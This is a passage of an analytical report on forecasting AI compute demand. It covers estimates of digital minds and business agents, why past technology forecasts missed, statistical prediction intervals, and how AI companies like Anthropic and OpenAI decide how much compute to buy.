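| 2035 | 253 million | 2.5 billion | 20 billion |
| 2040 | 561 million | 5.2 billion | 43 billion |
| 2050 | 1.3 billion | 12 billion | 91 billion |

The means are much higher than the medians because some products will probably never appear but would be very numerous if they did. Virtual employees and researchers contribute little to the medians, since Shiller thinks companies may well do this work with software that has no personality or lasting goals. They contribute a lot to the means because the number of people doesn't limit how many a company could use, whereas it does limit the number of virtual friends, since each person has time for only a few.

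Only the means can be added across uses to give the same statistic for the total. Imagine three independent products, each with a 40% chance of selling a billion units and a 60% chance of selling none. Each median is zero, so the medians sum to zero. But there is a 78% chance that at least one product succeeds, and the median of the total is a billion. The median number of digital minds in 2050 is therefore probably higher than 1.3 billion. The last column assumes that every use reaches its own high value at the same time, so 91 billion is too high for a 97.5th percentile unless all the uses rise and fall together.

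People who quote the work can easily miss these distinctions. Shiller's abstract gives "hundreds of millions" of digital minds by 2050, but the medians in his table pass that level by 2035. His conclusion gives "low billions" for 2050, which fits the table better.

### Checking demand against the supply of chips

Shiller's second method estimates how many digital minds the world's chips could run. He takes a forecast of total computing power, assumes some share of it goes to digital minds, and divides that share by the compute one mind needs. In his moderate scenario, the world's chips can perform 3.25 × 10^25 FLOP/s in 2050.

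| Compute for one mind | Minds running at once on 0.01% of the chips | On 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Human brain (10^15 FLOP/s) | 3.3 million | 33 million |
| Llama-2 7B, a small language model from 2023 (1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/s) | 2.3 billion | 23 billion |

He considers shares from 0.001% to 10%, a 10,000-fold range, and thinks the most likely values are between 0.001% and 0.1%. He also lists a larger model, Llama-3 405B, as needing 8 × 10^14 FLOP/s, but his own rule of two operations per parameter gives about 8 × 10^13 at 100 tokens a second. With the corrected figure, the same chips could run ten times as many minds of that size.

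The table counts minds running at the same moment, while the first method counts all the minds people have. Shiller expects a virtual friend to be active for about six hours a week, so the chips needed to run one friend could serve 28 in turn. If all 1.3 billion minds in his 2050 median needed as much compute as a human brain, they would take about 4% of the world's chips if they ran constantly and about 0.15% if they ran six hours a week.

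Shiller concludes that compute is unlikely to be the main limit, and recent data support him for the near term. If the stock of chips grows 2.3x a year, as Epoch AI projects, from 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, it will provide about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP/s in 2030, twice the figure in Shiller's moderate scenario. A planner can't use this check to estimate how many digital minds people will want, and the range of possible shares of compute is so wide that the check can rule out only the most extreme forecasts of demand.

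Robots are a small part of these totals. A company can copy a virtual assistant at little cost, but it has to build each robot. Shiller also expects robots to remain a niche product for most of the next decade because their abilities will be limited. A planner who needs the number of robots should therefore forecast it separately.

### Forecasts of business agents

The most widely quoted forecast of business agents is 1.3 billion by 2028. It comes from a short IDC report of May 2025, which Microsoft sponsored, according to a footnote on one of its slides (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft used the figure to promote Agent 365, a program it launched that November to help companies keep track of their agents. Windows Central's *Microsoft doubles down on agentic AI* mentions the sponsorship, but Carrier Management (2025) presents the number as Microsoft's own expectation. Carrier Management also reports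 that some customers had used agents successfully to write code while others had struggled to get them working.

IDC soon lowered its forecast. A model it completed in December 2025 projects just over a billion agents by 2029, fewer than it had previously forecast for 2028, according to the slides *Preparing for the Agent Economy* (Perilli, 2026). Cyber Magazine (2026) reports that the new figure is 40 times the number in 2025, which implies about 25 million agents in 2025 and growth of about 2.5x a year. At a steady rate, there would be about 400 million in 2028, less than a third of the earlier forecast. The drop could be smaller if IDC expects growth to slow towards 2029. Part of it may also come from a change in what IDC counts, as the newer model covers "actively deployed" agents, including those built into other software.

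Each of these agents would do little, according to Perilli's slides. Together, the billion agents would perform 217 billion actions and use 3.7 trillion tokens a day, or 217 actions and 3,700 tokens each. That is about 17 tokens per action, roughly a dozen words, so most actions must be very simple unless IDC counts tokens in an unusual way. (The slides label the unit "tokens/calls".) At Epoch AI's median rate, the billion agents would do the work of about 1.4 million people. OpenAI's models were already generating about five times as many tokens in 2025 as these agents would use.

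Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, had a more ambitious target. In September 2024 its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said he wanted a billion agents with customers within 12 months (Fortune, 2024). In announcing the launch of Agentforce, its product for building agents, Salesforce gave the date as the end of 2025, B&T reported. Benioff also wanted tens of thousands of customers to be using Agentforce by January 2025, according to a December article in Fortune (2024).

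A billion agents spread across Salesforce's 50,000 customers would be 20,000 per customer. The consulting firm McKinsey, which has 40,000 employees, says it has about 25,000 agents, so the average Salesforce customer would have needed almost as many as McKinsey. IDC's figures imply that all software companies together had about 25 million agents in 2025. On that count, Salesforce must have missed its target of a billion by a factor of at least 40. It could have come closer only by defining agents much more broadly, for example by counting each conversation with a customer as a separate agent.

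In March 2026, Jensen Huang said that in ten years Nvidia would "hopefully" have 75,000 employees working with 7.5 million agents, or 100 agents per employee (Angelo, 2026, *Jensen Huang just painted the most bold image of AI's future*). Nvidia had 42,000 employees at the time. The company sells the chips that run agents, and Huang introduced a set of tools for building agents at the event where he made this statement.

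McKinsey's ratio is about 0.6 agents per employee, so Huang's is 160 times higher. For a billion office workers (an invented round number), McKinsey's ratio gives about 600 million agents and Huang's gives 100 billion. The choice of ratio changes the result far more than any plausible error in the number of workers.

Chip supply again helps identify forecasts that need a closer look. At the rate in Nvidia's tests, running 7.5 million agents at once would take about 130,000 GB300 chips. That is only about 4% of the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, so Nvidia could easily supply its own staff. Running 100 billion agents at once would take about 1.7 billion GB300s, roughly 500 times the combined number of GB200s and GB300s sold by then. Better chips would reduce the requirement, and many agents would sit idle most of the time, but anyone who extends Huang's ratio to the whole economy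 still has to explain where the compute would come from.

### What the forecasters sell

Many of these forecasts come from companies that benefit when customers expect rapid growth.

| Forecast | Source and its business | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 50 billion devices by 2020 | Ericsson and Cisco, network equipment | About 23 billion in January 2020 |
| A trillion devices by 2015 | IBM, computers and software | About 16 billion |
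| A billion agents by the end of 2025 | Salesforce, software for building agents | About 25 million from all suppliers, by IDC's figures |
| 1.3 billion agents by 2028 | IDC, market research, with Microsoft as sponsor | IDC now projects about a billion by 2029 |
| 100 agents per Nvidia employee by 2036 | Nvidia, AI chips and agent software | Too early to judge |

Janna Anderson of Elon University helped survey more than 1,600 experts in 2013 about the future of connected devices. She told IEEE Spectrum that people marketing the technology, or whose income depended on enthusiasm for it, were more likely to make enthusiastic predictions. Some of the companies' figures were also closer to sales targets than to central forecasts. Vestberg and Benioff both used the word "vision" and gave no probability.

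A planner can't correct for this by dividing every company's figure by two, because the errors in the table range from a factor of about two to about 60, and companies sometimes underestimate their own markets. Vestberg told Mehta that many people in the wireless industry once expected subscriptions to level off at a billion worldwide. By the end of 2009 there were more than 4.6 billion, partly because some people had more than one. Network planners who had treated a billion as the limit would have built far too little.

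## How wrong past forecasts were, and the intervals that follow

A planner can measure how far similar forecasts have missed and how fast the misses grew with the number of years ahead. Those errors give a prediction interval that doesn't rely on the forecaster's own confidence, though no single correction factor fits all these forecasts. Famous failures would overstate the typical error, because people remember them for their size, but they can show how a trend goes wrong.

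### OpenAI's compute trend of 2018

In 2018, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* estimated that the compute used to train well-known AI systems grew 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from 2017. This compute doubled every 3.4 months, or grew roughly tenfold a year. From 1959 to 2012 it had doubled only about every two years.

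OpenAI thought the trend could last "several more years" and that it would be a mistake to be confident of a slowdown in the short term. It argued that developers could afford many more chips, since the world was spending $1 trillion a year on computer hardware. But it made no firm forecast, and wrote that past trends couldn't show how long the growth would last.

OpenAI's trend ended almost at once. The forum post *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* counts less than one doubling between 2018 and 2021, compared with about ten in the three years before. Staying on the trend would have required a model trained with about 100 times the compute of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. Lohn and Musser's *AI and Compute* (2022) estimates that one of the largest models of 2020 used 600,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, only twice the figure for AlphaGo Zero. OpenAI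 aimed for estimates accurate to within a factor of two or three, so measurement error can't explain a hundredfold miss.

The likely cause appears in OpenAI's history of the period. From 2012 to 2014, most researchers trained on one to eight chips. By 2016 the largest projects used 10 to 100, and one later experiment used 800. A large company can easily afford to go from one chip to several hundred, but it can't repeat that increase every two years for long. The largest runs already needed hardware costing several million dollars. Starting from $5 million (an assumed figure), tenfold growth a year would reach the world's entire $1 trillion hardware budget in a little over five years. If chips also improved by 49% a year in performance per dollar, the rate since 2023 in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, it would take about six and a half years, though OpenAI had described such limits as "far away".

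Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, warned within weeks that growth at this rate would soon become unaffordable. *AI and Compute* later calculated that, on the 2018 trend, training a single model would have cost more than the annual output of the US economy by June 2026, or by November 2026 if compute kept getting cheaper.

A forecast made then that extended the lull would have had a larger error in the other direction. Epoch AI finds that training compute for leading language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020. The largest training run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly 1,700 times as much as the 2020 model. At the 2018 to 2021 pace of one doubling every three years, the record would have grown about threefold by 2025, so the forecast would have been too low by a factor of more than 500.

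### Internet traffic in the late 1990s

People in the telecoms industry used to claim Internet traffic was doubling every three months, or every hundred days. Odlyzko's *off-topic*, a summary he sent to a network operators' mailing list in 2010, links the claim to WorldCom and its Internet subsidiary UUNet. Others repeated it. Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the US telecoms regulator, wrote that data traffic had doubled every 90 days in 1999. The head of LINX, a London exchange where networks swap traffic, said its traffic doubled "every hundred days or so", according to Odlyzko's slides, *Internet traffic growth*.

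In *Internet growth*, a paper he wrote at AT&T's research laboratory, Odlyzko estimated that traffic on the main US networks had grown about 100% a year since early 1997, as it had in the early 1990s. He had to piece this together because most Internet providers didn't publish their figures. The consulting firm RHK put growth at about 200% a year, but J. P. Morgan and McKinsey agreed with him in their study.

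Odlyzko also showed that the claim was impossible. Traffic that doubles every three months grows 16-fold a year, or nearly 17 million-fold from the end of 1994 to the end of 2000. The main US network carried about 15 terabytes a month at the start of that period, so by the end each of 500 million users would have averaged about 1.5 million bits per second, day and night. Most of them had modems that could send at most 28,000 bits per second and used them for less than an hour a day.

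The claim had some basis, because traffic doubled every three or four months for a short time in 1995 and 1996. A forecast that extended the three-month doubling from the end of 1996 would have put growth by the end of 2000 at about 65,000-fold. Traffic grew about 16-fold on Odlyzko's estimate, so the forecast would have been about 4,000 times too high. On RHK's estimate, it would have been about 800 times too high.

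Companies used the claim to justify investment. In 2000 the head of Level 3, which built fibre networks, told financial analysts that traffic was doubling every three or four months and that the supply of fibre in the US couldn't possibly meet demand. Coffman and Odlyzko's *Growth of the Internet* attributes the telecoms crash of 2000 to investors realising that the capacity in place and under construction greatly exceeded actual traffic.

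In both cases the growth was real, but it came from a few unusual years. A few minutes of calculation also shows that one trend was incompatible with the world's hardware budget and the other with the speed of a modem.

### Forecasts that were too low

Forecasters have also underestimated growth, even when they were enthusiastic about the technology. Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people predicted how AI would develop during 2025. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI by the end of the year was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

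Part of the error came from an outdated starting value. The survey gave current revenue as $4.7 billion, using an OpenAI figure from August 2024, but by the end of 2024 it was about $6.4 billion. If respondents took $4.7 billion as the year-end revenue, the outdated value accounts for a factor of about 1.4. They also expected revenue to grow 3.4x, but it grew 4.8x, which accounts for another factor of 1.4. Many said they were extending past growth of 2x to 3x a year.

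The same respondents did better on AI test scores. They predicted 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the result was 40.7%. They were too low on Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills (62% predicted, 82% actual), and too high on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test (88% predicted, 80.9% actual). But they greatly overestimated public concern about technology. Epoch AI suggests that respondents did worse on real-world effects partly because they had less good data to extrapolate from. Compute buyers have the same difficulty, since they need to forecast revenue as well as technical progress.

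For decades, forecasters underestimated the cost of US nuclear power by roughly a factor of three. Farmer and Lafond (2015) give this as an example of the danger of relying on expert opinion in *How predictable is technological progress?*

| Forecast | Years ahead | Forecast divided by outcome | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, on OpenAI's 2018 trend | About 3 | About 100 | Spending couldn't keep growing at the same rate |
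| US Internet traffic, on the 1995–96 trend | 4 | About 4,000 | Two exceptional years |
| Revenue of three AI companies | 1 | 0.5 | Old starting figure and faster growth |
| Cost of US nuclear power | Various | About 0.3 | Unclear, possibly shared assumptions or interests |

The first two rows show the result of extending the trend, and anyone who forecast at the time may not have published those exact figures. The table can't provide an interval, because it leaves out all the forecasts that turned out roughly right. For example, AI 2027's count of chips for 2025 was only about 10% too low.

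### A formula for extended trends

Farmer and Lafond avoided this selection problem by applying one simple forecasting method to many technologies and recording every error. They assumed that the logarithm of a technology's cost follows a random walk with drift, meaning that it changes each year by an average amount plus a random shock. Each shock is permanent, so it shifts the starting point for every later year. The same model can describe a growing quantity such as computing capacity.

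The forecaster doesn't know the true average change and has to estimate it from the last *m* yearly changes. The estimate is the total change over that period divided by *m*, so it depends only on the first and last values. The forecaster then extends that rate for *t* years.

The error has two parts. The shocks during the *t* years add up, and if their standard deviation is *s*, they contribute *s²t* to the variance of the error. The estimated growth rate is also wrong by some amount, with a variance of *s²/m*. Because the forecaster applies that rate for *t* years, it contributes *s²t²/m*. Adding the two gives

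*variance of the error = s²(t + t²/m)*

The first term produces the square-root rule that Chatfield warned about, and the second comes from uncertainty about the growth rate. The two are equal when *t* equals *m*, so a forecast that reaches as far ahead as the data go back has twice the variance that the square-root rule gives.

In an invented series with *s* = 0.2, growth in a typical year is about 20% above or below trend. With ten years of data, the variance of a five-year forecast is 0.04 × 7.5 = 0.3, and the standard deviation is 0.55. A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations each way, or 0.90 in logarithms. In ordinary units, it runs from the central figure divided by 2.5 to the central figure times 2.5. For a ten-year forecast, the factor is 4.4.

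Two corrections make the interval wider. The forecaster has to estimate *s* from the same ten changes, so Farmer and Lafond replace the bell curve with Student's t-distribution, which gives more probability to large errors. Shocks also tend to persist, with good years following good years, so Farmer and Lafond add a correlation between neighbouring years. The table shows the effect of applying each correction in turn to the invented series.

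| Years ahead | Growth rate known exactly | Growth rate estimated | *s* estimated too | Shocks also correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 4.4 | 5.2 | 8.8 |

Each number is the factor by which to multiply and divide the central forecast. The last column is approximate because the formula for correlated shocks is less accurate with so few years of data. The corrections barely change the factor for next year but double it at ten years.

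### How the formula did on past technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested the method on 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, televisions, beer and many industrial chemicals. For each one, they forecast costs up to 20 years ahead from every possible past year, using the five most recent yearly changes in cost before that year. This gave them 6,391 forecasts to compare with actual costs.

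The errors grew with the number of years ahead almost exactly as the formula predicts. But with independent shocks, the formula predicted a mean squared error only about half the actual one. With correlated shocks, it matched the size of the errors at nearly every horizon and how often large errors occurred. Farmer and Lafond chose the strength of the correlation to fit these errors, so part of the match was guaranteed. When they instead estimated the correlation from the individual technologies, it was much weaker and fit the errors less well.

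Forecast errors fell as the data behind each forecast increased from 4 yearly changes to 16, which suggests that the average rates of improvement were fairly stable. At the longest horizons, progress was slightly slower than forecast, though few of the series are long enough to test this.

Farmer and Lafond's choice of technologies probably makes the forecasting record look a little too good. They started with 66 and dropped 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant fall over the whole period. A forecaster in the middle of that period couldn't have known which ones to drop. Farmer and Lafond report, however, that the basic results don't depend much on which data they include.

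Switching to another standard method wouldn't have removed the errors. Wright's law predicts cost from the total number of units ever made, whereas Moore's law, in the general form Farmer and Lafond use, predicts it from time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the two and found that their errors mostly had the same sign and a similar size. Similar forecasts from the two methods therefore don't independently confirm each other.

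Some technologies improve much more steadily than others, and the fast ones are usually the least steady. The next table uses Farmer and Lafond's figures for four technologies to show the 90% interval from ten years of data, without either of the two corrections.

| Technology | Average yearly fall in cost | *s* | Factor at 5 years | Factor at 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | 10% | 0.15 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
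| Transistors | 39% | 0.24 | 3.0 | 5.8 |
| DRAM (computer memory) | 36% | 0.38 | 5.5 | 16 |
| DNA sequencing | 57% | 0.83 | 42 | 450 |

The method gives a useful forecast for solar panels. Using 33 years of data and the correction for correlated shocks, Farmer and Lafond estimated only about a 5% chance that panels would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013. The ten-year interval for DNA sequencing spans a factor of 450 in each direction, which makes it almost useless for planning.

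### Applying the formula to AI compute

The invented interval for Europe's AI data centres, 7 to 63 GW, extends a factor of three either side of the central forecast over about five years. The formula gives that width when *s* is 0.24 and the forecaster has ten years of data. Using this interval therefore means assuming that AI compute grows as steadily as transistors improved, and that forecasters have a much longer record of it than they do.

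AI compute has been less steady than that. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of chips sold each quarter grew about 6x in 2023 and has grown about 2.5x a year since. If growth had been exactly 2.5x in each of the three years after 2023, *s* would be 0.44 over the four years, slightly above the figure for DRAM. Farmer and Lafond found that *s* rises with the rate of improvement across the 53 technologies. Their fitted line gives about 0.7 for a technology improving 2.5x a year, although few of their technologies improved nearly that fast.

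With *s* at 0.44 and only four yearly changes, the 90% interval at five years would extend by a factor of about 30 in each direction, before any allowance for correlated shocks. More frequent data wouldn't narrow it much. Quarterly figures would improve the estimate of *s*, but the growth estimate would still depend on the first and last values, which are only four years apart.

We can infer very little about 2031 from past growth alone. The forecasts are more informative because they also use knowledge about factories, power lines and building projects. The limit on lithography machines rules out the top of any interval this wide but doesn't narrow the lower half, so it helps a planner worried about overbuilding much less than one worried about a shortage.

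Because the record is so short, the estimated growth rate depends heavily on which years are included. In January 2026 Epoch AI reported that the world's AI computing capacity was doubling every 7 months. By October, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* gave a doubling time of 9 months for newly sold capacity since 2024. The two figures measure slightly different things, and the second leaves out the surge of 2023. Extending the first rate for five years gives a result about four times as high as extending the second.

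The formula also assumes that the average growth rate stays the same. Farmer and Lafond's data contain several changes of trend, so the errors they measured make some allowance for such changes, but it may be too small for AI. If a forecaster in 2018 had applied the formula to OpenAI's trend, using five years of data and both corrections, *s* would have had to be about 0.8 for the 90% interval to just include the hundredfold error three years later. That is close to the figure for DNA sequencing, the most volatile of the 53 technologies.

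The trend could soon change again, since training compute has been growing about twice as fast each year as sales of new chips. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says that releasing a model 100 times larger every two years would require a tenfold increase in computing capacity each year, which he considers unrealistic. Planners can anticipate this kind of limit, but a formula that uses only past growth leaves it out.

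Forecasts can also change what people do. The claims about Internet traffic encouraged companies to build capacity, and if cheap capacity had created enough new demand, the forecast could have been partly self-fulfilling. Some evidence suggests that this doesn't happen quickly. Odlyzko followed the link between Switzerland's academic network and the United States, where traffic grew 88% a year from 1996 to early 2001. In December 1998 the operators tripled the capacity of the badly congested link. Traffic grew faster for a short time, then returned to its usual growth rate. Later increases in capacity had no major effect.

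A forecast of shortage can prevent the shortage by prompting companies to expand. ASML's expansion, for example, will make a shortage of AI chips less severe. Past errors in forecasting the price of beer or polystyrene probably reflect little of this effect, since few companies built factories because of a published forecast. In AI, chipmakers, utilities and investors all read the same few projections.

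### Intervals from a forecaster's own record

Organisations that publish forecasts every year can measure their uncertainty more directly. They collect their past errors for each number of years ahead and place the same spread around the new forecast. The method dates from 1971, and statisticians call the result an empirical prediction interval.

For example, suppose an agency has made five forecasts of data-centre capacity five years ahead, and the ratios of forecast to outcome were 0.6, 0.9, 1.2, 1.8 and 2.5. The logarithms of these ratios have a standard deviation of 0.56. If the errors follow a bell curve, the 90% interval extends by a factor of about 2.5 each way, so a new forecast of 100 GW has an interval from 40 to 250 GW. With only five errors, the agency should use the t-distribution, which increases the factor to 3.3 and gives an interval from 30 to 330 GW.

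*Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting* (Kaack, Apt and colleagues, 2017) tested this approach on 18 quantities from the *Annual Energy Outlook*, the main set of projections from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA). The quantities included oil prices, coal production and electricity sales. The study started with the errors up to 2002 and checked the resulting intervals against forecasts published from 2003 to 2014.

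The EIA publishes a central projection and several scenarios, such as high and low economic growth. Kaack and colleagues found that, on average, the range between the lowest and highest scenarios contained only 14% of the actual values. The EIA attaches no probability to that range, so it never promised better coverage. But a planner who had treated the range as an 80% interval would have expected 20% of the actual values to fall outside it, when on average 86% did.

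Kaack and colleagues found that intervals based on past errors did significantly better for every quantity, using a score that rewards narrow intervals but penalises those that miss. The best method overall, and one of the simplest, was a bell curve centred on the EIA's projection with the standard deviation of its past errors. It came first for 9 of the 18 quantities. Copying the exact pattern of past errors usually did worse, probably because 30 years of forecasts provide too few errors to show the pattern reliably.

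They also tried to correct the EIA's bias. If past projections had typically been 10% too high, for example, they lowered the new one to match. For most quantities this made the forecast worse, because the bias hadn't lasted. Past errors were a better guide to the width of the interval than to its centre. A planner should be wary of shifting a forecast just because the same source was too high last time, though this applies to an agency's yearly projections and not necessarily to the sales targets in the previous section.

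The method fails when conditions change. US electricity sales were nearly flat during the test period, and assuming no change from the latest value was more accurate than the EIA's projections for 10 of the 18 quantities. An interval based on errors from those years could be too narrow for a period when data centres are pushing demand up. The bell curve can also understate the chance of extreme errors, which are common in energy forecasting. Some past projections were off by several hundred per cent.

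Few forecasters of AI compute have a record long enough for this method, so planners still depend on intervals stated by experts. Experts know facts that a formula leaves out, such as how many lithography machines ASML has already sold. But Farmer and Lafond point out that experts often share the same information, follow one another or have an interest in the result, and that their accuracy is very hard to assess. They recommend using statistical methods alongside expert opinion.

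The AI survey offers a very small test of stated probabilities. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for cybersecurity during 2025, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and 65% for AI systems acting on their own. All three ratings rose. If the events were independent and the probabilities correct, there was a 12% chance of this happening, which is weak evidence that respondents expected too little change.

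Stated intervals can also be too narrow when they are used for forecasts they weren't estimated for. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4x to 6x for the yearly growth of training compute since 2020. Extended over five years, those rates give a total increase of between about 1,000-fold and 7,800-fold, with a central figure of about 3,100-fold. This range covers only the uncertainty about past growth, and leaves out the shocks of the next five years and any change in the trend. Like the oil-price intervals in Draper's study, it also assumes that the model is right.

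Epoch AI's 2024 range for the chips available to one training run in 2030 extends by a factor of four to five on either side of the median. If that is a 90% interval, the formula would give the same width for a six-year forecast with ten years of data and an *s* of about 0.3, between the values for transistors and DRAM. Epoch AI had much less than ten years of data on AI chips, so its range is narrower than the trend alone could justify. A planner who relies on it is trusting Epoch AI's judgement about how quickly suppliers can expand packaging and memory production.

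## How much compute an AI company should buy

A forecast interval gives the range of compute a company might need. How much it should buy also depends on whether running short would cost more than having too much. Economists call this the newsvendor problem, after a newspaper seller who has to order the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one. AI companies similarly have to order most of their compute a year or two before they know what their customers will want.

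### The newsvendor rule

Imagine the seller deciding whether to order one more paper. If demand exceeds the order, the extra paper saves the cost of being one short. If it doesn't, the seller is left with one more unsold paper. The seller should keep adding papers until these two costs, each multiplied by its probability, are equal. At that point, the probability that the order covers demand is

*cost of one unit short / (cost of one unit short + cost of one unit unused)*

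In an invented example, an AI company forecasts a median need of 100 units of compute, with a log standard deviation of 0.55, so its 90% interval runs from 40 to 247. If a shortage costs four times as much per unit as a surplus, the company should buy 159 units, enough to cover demand 80% of the time. If the costs are reversed, the same forecast justifies buying only 63.

| Cost of a shortage relative to a surplus | Log standard deviation 0.3 | 0.55 | 1.0 |
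|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 78 | 63 | 43 |
| Equal | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 times | 129 | 159 | 232 |
| 19 times | 164 | 247 | 518 |

Greater uncertainty about demand moves the best purchase further from the median forecast, above it if a unit of shortage costs more than a unit of surplus and below it if a unit of shortage costs less. Suppose a unit of shortage costs four times as much as a unit of surplus, the median forecast is 100 units, and the natural log of demand has a standard deviation of 0.55. Buying 159 units instead of 100 then lowers the expected cost of forecast errors by about a quarter.

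The rule can also be used in reverse, to work out the relative costs that a margin implies. A grid planner who builds 37 GW for a central forecast of 21 GW, and accepts a one-in-five chance of falling short, is treating a shortage as four times as costly as a surplus. Building 63 GW for the same forecast implies that a shortage is 19 times as costly.

### What shortages and surpluses cost an AI company

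An AI company loses the profit on sales it can't serve when it runs out of compute, and loses what it paid for the unused part when it has too much. If the unused compute has no other value, the newsvendor fraction equals the company's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers. For example, if $1 of revenue takes 15 cents of compute, a shortage costs 85 cents and a surplus costs 15 cents, so the company should buy enough compute to cover demand 85% of the time.

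Anthropic's margin in the first half of 2026 was about that high, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. OpenAI's adjusted gross margin in 2025 was 33%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a simplified example in which $50 billion of compute supports $150 billion of revenue. The table applies the rule to all three cases, again with an invented median of 100 and log standard deviation of 0.55.

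| Case | Gross margin | Units to buy |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | 33% | 79 |
| Amodei's example | 67% | 127 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | 85% | 177 |

These are rough guides, because the rule uses the margin on the next sale and the companies report average margins. Anthropic's margin was also high partly because it didn't have enough compute to meet demand. It would probably earn less on each extra unit if it had plenty of compute.

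An AI company can use research to absorb either a surplus or a shortage of compute. Amodei told Patel that a company chooses its total compute in advance, and demand then determines how much is left for research. A surplus goes into training better models, though he expects diminishing returns. In a shortage, the company takes compute from research before it loses any sales. Anthropic had a lot of room to do this in the first half of 2026, when it spent at most 27% of its compute budget on serving customers and at least 66% on training, research and internal use. It could have doubled the serving budget by cutting those other uses by about 40%.

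A company can also rent extra compute at short notice. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic did this in the third quarter of 2026 and went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. If the whole $5 billion was an expense in that quarter, a 45% premium over long-term prices would account for the entire change. Anthropic made this loss after underestimating demand, because it paid for more compute instead of taking it all from research. Amodei had instead attributed losses to overestimating demand and profits to underestimating it.

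If a company could always rent compute at a 45% premium, a shortage would cost it an extra 45 cents per dollar of compute, less than the dollar it would lose on a unit it bought and didn't use. Under the rule, it would then buy 76 units, compared with 177 if a shortage meant losing the sale. Whether short-term compute will be available therefore matters more than the exact margin.

Recent evidence is mixed on whether a company can rent more compute when it runs short. In a newsletter that user nl posted on the SemiWiki forum in March 2026, SemiAnalysis analysts said they had asked every small cloud company they knew for a modest cluster and found everything taken. By May, the hourly price of renting a chip had risen about 30% since the start of the year, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic still found $5 billion worth of compute in the third quarter, so a large buyer could get it if it paid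 enough. But a company that plans to rely on this market will be renting when its competitors are also short of compute.

### Why Anthropic didn't buy for the highest case

Amodei expected AI systems as capable as "a country of geniuses" within one to three years, so Patel asked him why Anthropic wasn't buying far more compute. Amodei replied that he was fairly confident about the technology but much less sure how soon it would bring in revenue. He thought the delay could be one or two years, or possibly five.

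At the start of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was running at about $10 billion a year and had been growing tenfold a year. At that rate, it would reach $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. Anthropic could have ordered $1 trillion of compute a year to match. But if growth slowed to fivefold a year, revenue at the end of 2027 would be only $250 billion, a quarter of the yearly bill. Amodei said the company would go bankrupt even with $800 billion of revenue.

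The newsvendor rule assumes that each unused unit costs the same as the last. That assumption fails when one more unused unit could bankrupt the company. A company with high margins might therefore buy less than the rule implies. Amodei said Anthropic had bought enough compute for strong growth but not for tenfold growth.

Patel objected that a company might have to buy more if a competitor did. Amodei agreed that buying more had some benefit, but said the competitor might go bankrupt first. His argument is strongest against the $1 trillion order. It doesn't show how much less a company should buy, which depends on how much cash it has to survive a bad year.

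Demand then grew faster than Anthropic had prepared for. At a developer conference in May, Amodei said the company had planned for anything from slow to tenfold growth, but had seen annualised growth of 80-fold in the first quarter, according to CEOInterviews' *Dario Amodei on company growth*. He blamed this for the company's difficulties with compute, and Anthropic rented a data centre from Elon Musk's company, a direct competitor, as Fortune (2026) reported.

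After one quarter, the gap between actual and planned revenue was smaller than the eightfold gap between the two annual growth rates. Revenue that grows eighty-fold a year triples in a quarter, while revenue that grows tenfold a year multiplies by 1.78. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue went from $9 billion to $30 billion that quarter. Growth at the tenfold annual rate, the top of the planned range, would have brought it to $16 billion, so actual revenue was about 1.9 times the highest planned figure. A planner who treated the error as eightfold would choose a margin that was much too large.

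The high rate did not last either. Revenue grew 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026). The third-quarter rate is equivalent to about 4.7-fold growth a year. If Anthropic had bought compute in April for 80-fold growth, it would have been preparing for revenue of $720 billion a year by December. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or $68 billion a year.

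### OpenAI's rising plans

OpenAI has raised its plans for compute several times, although the published figures cover different things. In February 2026 it told investors that it was aiming for about $600 billion of compute by 2030. A July presentation put the figure at $856 billion, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*.

| Figure | Amount ($ billion) | What it covers |
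|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's target for investors, February 2026 | About 600 | Compute to 2030 |
| OpenAI's internal forecast, early 2026 | 665 | Training and running models to 2030 |
| OpenAI's presentation, July 2026 | About 856 | Compute and infrastructure, 2026 to 2030 |
| Anthropic's filing, November 2026 | 452 | Contracts and leases to the end of 2030 |

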